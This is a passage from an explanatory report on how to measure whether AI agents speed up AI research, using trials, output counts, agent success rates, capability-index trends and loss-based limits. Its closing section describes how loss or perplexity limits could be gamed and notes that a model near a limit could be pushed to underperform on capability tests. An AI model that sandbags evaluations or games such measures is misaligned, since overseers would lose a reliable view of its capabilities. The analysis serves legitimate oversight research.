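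The laboratory can then plant errors to measure how well the whole arrangement works. Suppose it plants 20 in a set of reports, and its reviewers find 16 of them as well as 12 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 80%, so the reports probably had 15 real errors and still have three. With only 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%, which would leave between one and nine real errors unfound. The laboratory should include omissions among the planted errors and leave some reports untouched, so that it can count false alarms and reviewers don't know whether there is anything to find.

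Finally, the laboratory can divide a fuzzy question into parts that it can test. To decide whether the recipe will help a model a hundred times larger, it can measure the saving at three and ten times the original size and check whether the saving lasts in a longer run. The narrower question that remains is whether the trend will continue from ten times to a hundred. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some parts will always need judgement, and that the answers are hard to combine when they share a weakness. Here, the smaller trials may all use the same data, which would make two successes weaker evidence than they appear.

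Before the large run, several people can separately record their estimates of the probability that the trend will continue. After a few dozen such decisions, the laboratory will know whose estimates to trust. It can't learn this way from safety assessments, where one wrong answer might be a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on finished research that is newer than the model's training data, since people already know how it turned out.

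## Measuring whether automation speeds up AI development as a whole

A laboratory can train its old recipe and its new one side by side, but it can't run a second copy of itself that never used AI. The baseline for the whole laboratory is the progress its staff would have made over the same months, with the same processors and no agents. The quantity of interest is

speed-up = actual rate of progress / rate of progress without AI

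Researchers can estimate the top of this fraction, with difficulty. Nobody can observe the bottom, so every study puts something else in its place.

| Evidence | What replaces the missing baseline | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Tasks or people assigned by chance to work without AI | It covers single tasks, and people may hold back the ones that suit AI best |
| Count of output | Earlier output, or colleagues who don't use AI | More code may not mean more progress |
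| Share of tasks agents complete | Nothing | The kinds of task that people hand over change |
| Staff estimates | What staff imagine they would have done | People misjudge their own speed |
| Trend in a capability index | The earlier trend | The trend might have changed anyway |

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the measurement. Suppose a laboratory is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, but more staff and better data would have raised it to 1.3 times the old rate without AI. AI has then sped up progress by a factor of 1.9/1.3, or about 1.5.

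### The limit set by judging

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Writing code and running experiments takes seven of them, and judging what to try and whether the results are real takes three. If agents speed up only the first part, by a factor g, and judging takes a share j of the original time, then

speed-up = 1 / (j + (1 − j)/g)

With j = 0.3, making generation twice as fast makes the project 1.5 times as fast, and making generation ten times as fast makes the project 2.7 times as fast. If generation took no time at all, the project would be 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. At the tenfold speed-up, judging takes up three of the project's 3.7 weeks.

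Amdahl's law also applies here, and the limit on speedup depends on how long judging takes. If agents' work takes twice as long to check as people's, judging takes six weeks and the limit falls to 1.7. If AI reviewers instead halve the original judging time, the limit rises to 6.7, but this is a real gain only if they are about as accurate as the people they replace.

### Trials of developers

Randomized trials come closest to observing the baseline, because chance decides who works without AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a random subset of developers an assistant that suggested code completions. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true effect could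 plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown instead. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown result is now out of date. The developers' mistaken belief is still relevant because many later claims of speed-up rely on what staff report.

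METR (2026) reported in February that when it repeated the study, its sample was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help a lot, and probably also some of the heaviest AI users. METR attributes this mainly to rising expectations of AI, though the second study also paid $50 an hour instead of $150. METR therefore thinks its new estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI makes the developer 1.1 times as fast on 80 of them and four times as fast on the other 20. With AI, all 100 tasks take about 78 hours, a speed-up of 1.29. If the developer keeps the 20 out of the trial, the trial measures a speed-up of only 1.10. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so trials become less reliable as the speed-up grows.

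Even a perfect trial measures only how fast people finish tasks. A laboratory whose developers all finish their tasks sooner may still have to wait for processors or for someone to decide which result to build on.

### Counting what developers produce

Companies can count output without asking anyone to give up AI. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The share of changes the company later reverted did not rise.

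To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same that month. By this measure, AI increased output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at the same time in early 2026. It might have come from better models that everyone used or from something unrelated to AI, so He and colleagues can say only that AI's effect lies between 1.5 and 2.09. Their comparison group was already small by then, and a laboratory where everyone uses agents would have no comparison group at all.

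People don't seem to have responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company got around the limit on human review largely by handing reviews to AI. The flat revert rate is some evidence that quality didn't collapse, but reverts don't capture unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

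The gain also depends on where in the process it is measured. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. App marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total usage did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the losses to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. If we assume, for illustration, that the two start with equal weight and human effort stays fixed, the standard formula implies that doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%.

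The same problem arises with a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated the implied gain in a researcher's total output, assuming that the new code is as useful as the old. If coding used to take half the researcher's time, and more code can partly make up for less of the other work, then under a common economic model total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

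If the other work is a strict bottleneck, however, the researcher can't use more than twice as much code, so most of the extra code from an eightfold increase would add little. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, and notes that others at METR disagree. The data on releases give a reason to doubt the assumption about usefulness. A commenter on the note described a similar experience with a team that could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

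### Shares of tasks and staff estimates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter had also reached a record, though OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too. OpenAI considers these measurements consistent with a meaningful speed-up, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the counts, because the tasks agents can't do will become the bottleneck as agents take over more of the work.

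The September account also found that agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July. A second account in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), includes more recent rates, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main ones. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours.

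Some of this rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, since the mix changed over the period. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks (writing the software that runs trained models). If these were the only two kinds of task, increasing the share of checks from one-third to two-thirds would raise the overall success rate from 43% to 61%, even if the agents did not improve.

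A success rate also doesn't show how much time agents save. Suppose a researcher needs half an hour to explain a three-hour task to an agent and check the result, and has to do the task by hand when the agent fails. At a success rate of 46%, the task takes 2.1 hours on average, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. If explaining and checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, and the agent slows the researcher down slightly. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

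Anthropic measures the share of its research and development work that AI leads, meaning that AI completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish this share along with figures on agent oversight and compute use. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings.

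Because the index weights tasks by human working time, the formula for the limit can be used to estimate roughly how much the 26% could speed up the laboratory. If that work took no time and nothing else changed, the laboratory would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the other 74%, or from useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

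Staff can account for all of this when they estimate their own speed-up, but they may do it badly. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and found it to be weak evidence, partly because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests the agents are valuable, but the trade was hypothetical.

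Even accurate answers to questions about speed can mislead. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a May survey, because AI may lead people to do extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but nine may be useless.

### Trends in capability indices

An index of model capability measures what the laboratory is trying to produce, so useless code does not raise it. The most detailed study of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

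METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

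METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

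The trend line is open to argument. dprkay, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had a Claude model redraw METR's graph in several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). One version shows a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration seems to fit fairly well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from a larger model happens once, while a faster rate continues.

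Anthropic's safety policy makes the choice of baseline even more important. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. On METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times the earlier average of about 15. If the fastest sustained rate in that earlier period had been 18 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.6. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, reads the published evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

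Whether a trend accelerates also depends on the units. If the length of task that models can complete goes from one hour to two, four and eight, the gains in hours keep growing, but each step is one doubling. Epoch AI therefore took the logarithm of METR's time horizon when it tested for acceleration across four measures. An index can also understate progress when models approach the top of its benchmarks, because further improvement barely raises the score. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues likewise report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

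METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where agents do best. InnovationEval suggests that coming up with a new method is much harder for them. In its opening summary, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding without limiting it to well-specified tasks, stating that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

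### What a steady trend can hide

A steady rise in a capability index can also mislead. For example, a laboratory might find no acceleration in its index while its staff say AI was a major factor in the latest gains.

Both could be true if improvements are getting harder to find. Without AI, for example, progress might have slowed to 70% of its old rate. If AI made research 1.4 times as fast, the index would keep rising at about the old rate, and AI would be responsible for nearly a third of the progress. A steady trend therefore shows that progress hasn't accelerated, but AI may still have contributed to it.

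The share of code changes that still need a person is also hard to interpret. Suppose it is 88%. If every change took the same human effort, automating the other 12% completely would make coding only 1.14 times as fast. But a person who used to spend a day writing a change may now spend ten minutes steering an agent, and that change would still count towards the 88%.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

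The latest proposal for measuring progress goes back to the loss in the training example. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 3.30 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. Unlike a benchmark, loss has no perfect score that models are about to reach.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Laboratories would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own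 loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

A laboratory close to a limit based on loss gains if its model looks worse than it is, which is the opposite of the usual incentive for an agent in a research loop to make its candidate look better. The simplest way to do this, which breaks no rule, would be to stop pretraining at the limit and use the processors for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. Because loss describes the model before that stage, the model would become more capable without any change in the reported loss.

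A laboratory could also change how it calculates perplexity. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 2.0 per token, for a total loss of 500. If another model splits the same passage into 200 longer tokens and predicts it equally well, its average loss is 2.5. Perplexity rises from 7.4 to 12.2 with no difference in ability. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, and an outside evaluator could choose the text to stop laboratories from picking passages their models predict badly.

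Neither precaution would detect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Detecting that requires testing the finished model, and a laboratory near a limit would have a reason to do badly on those tests too.
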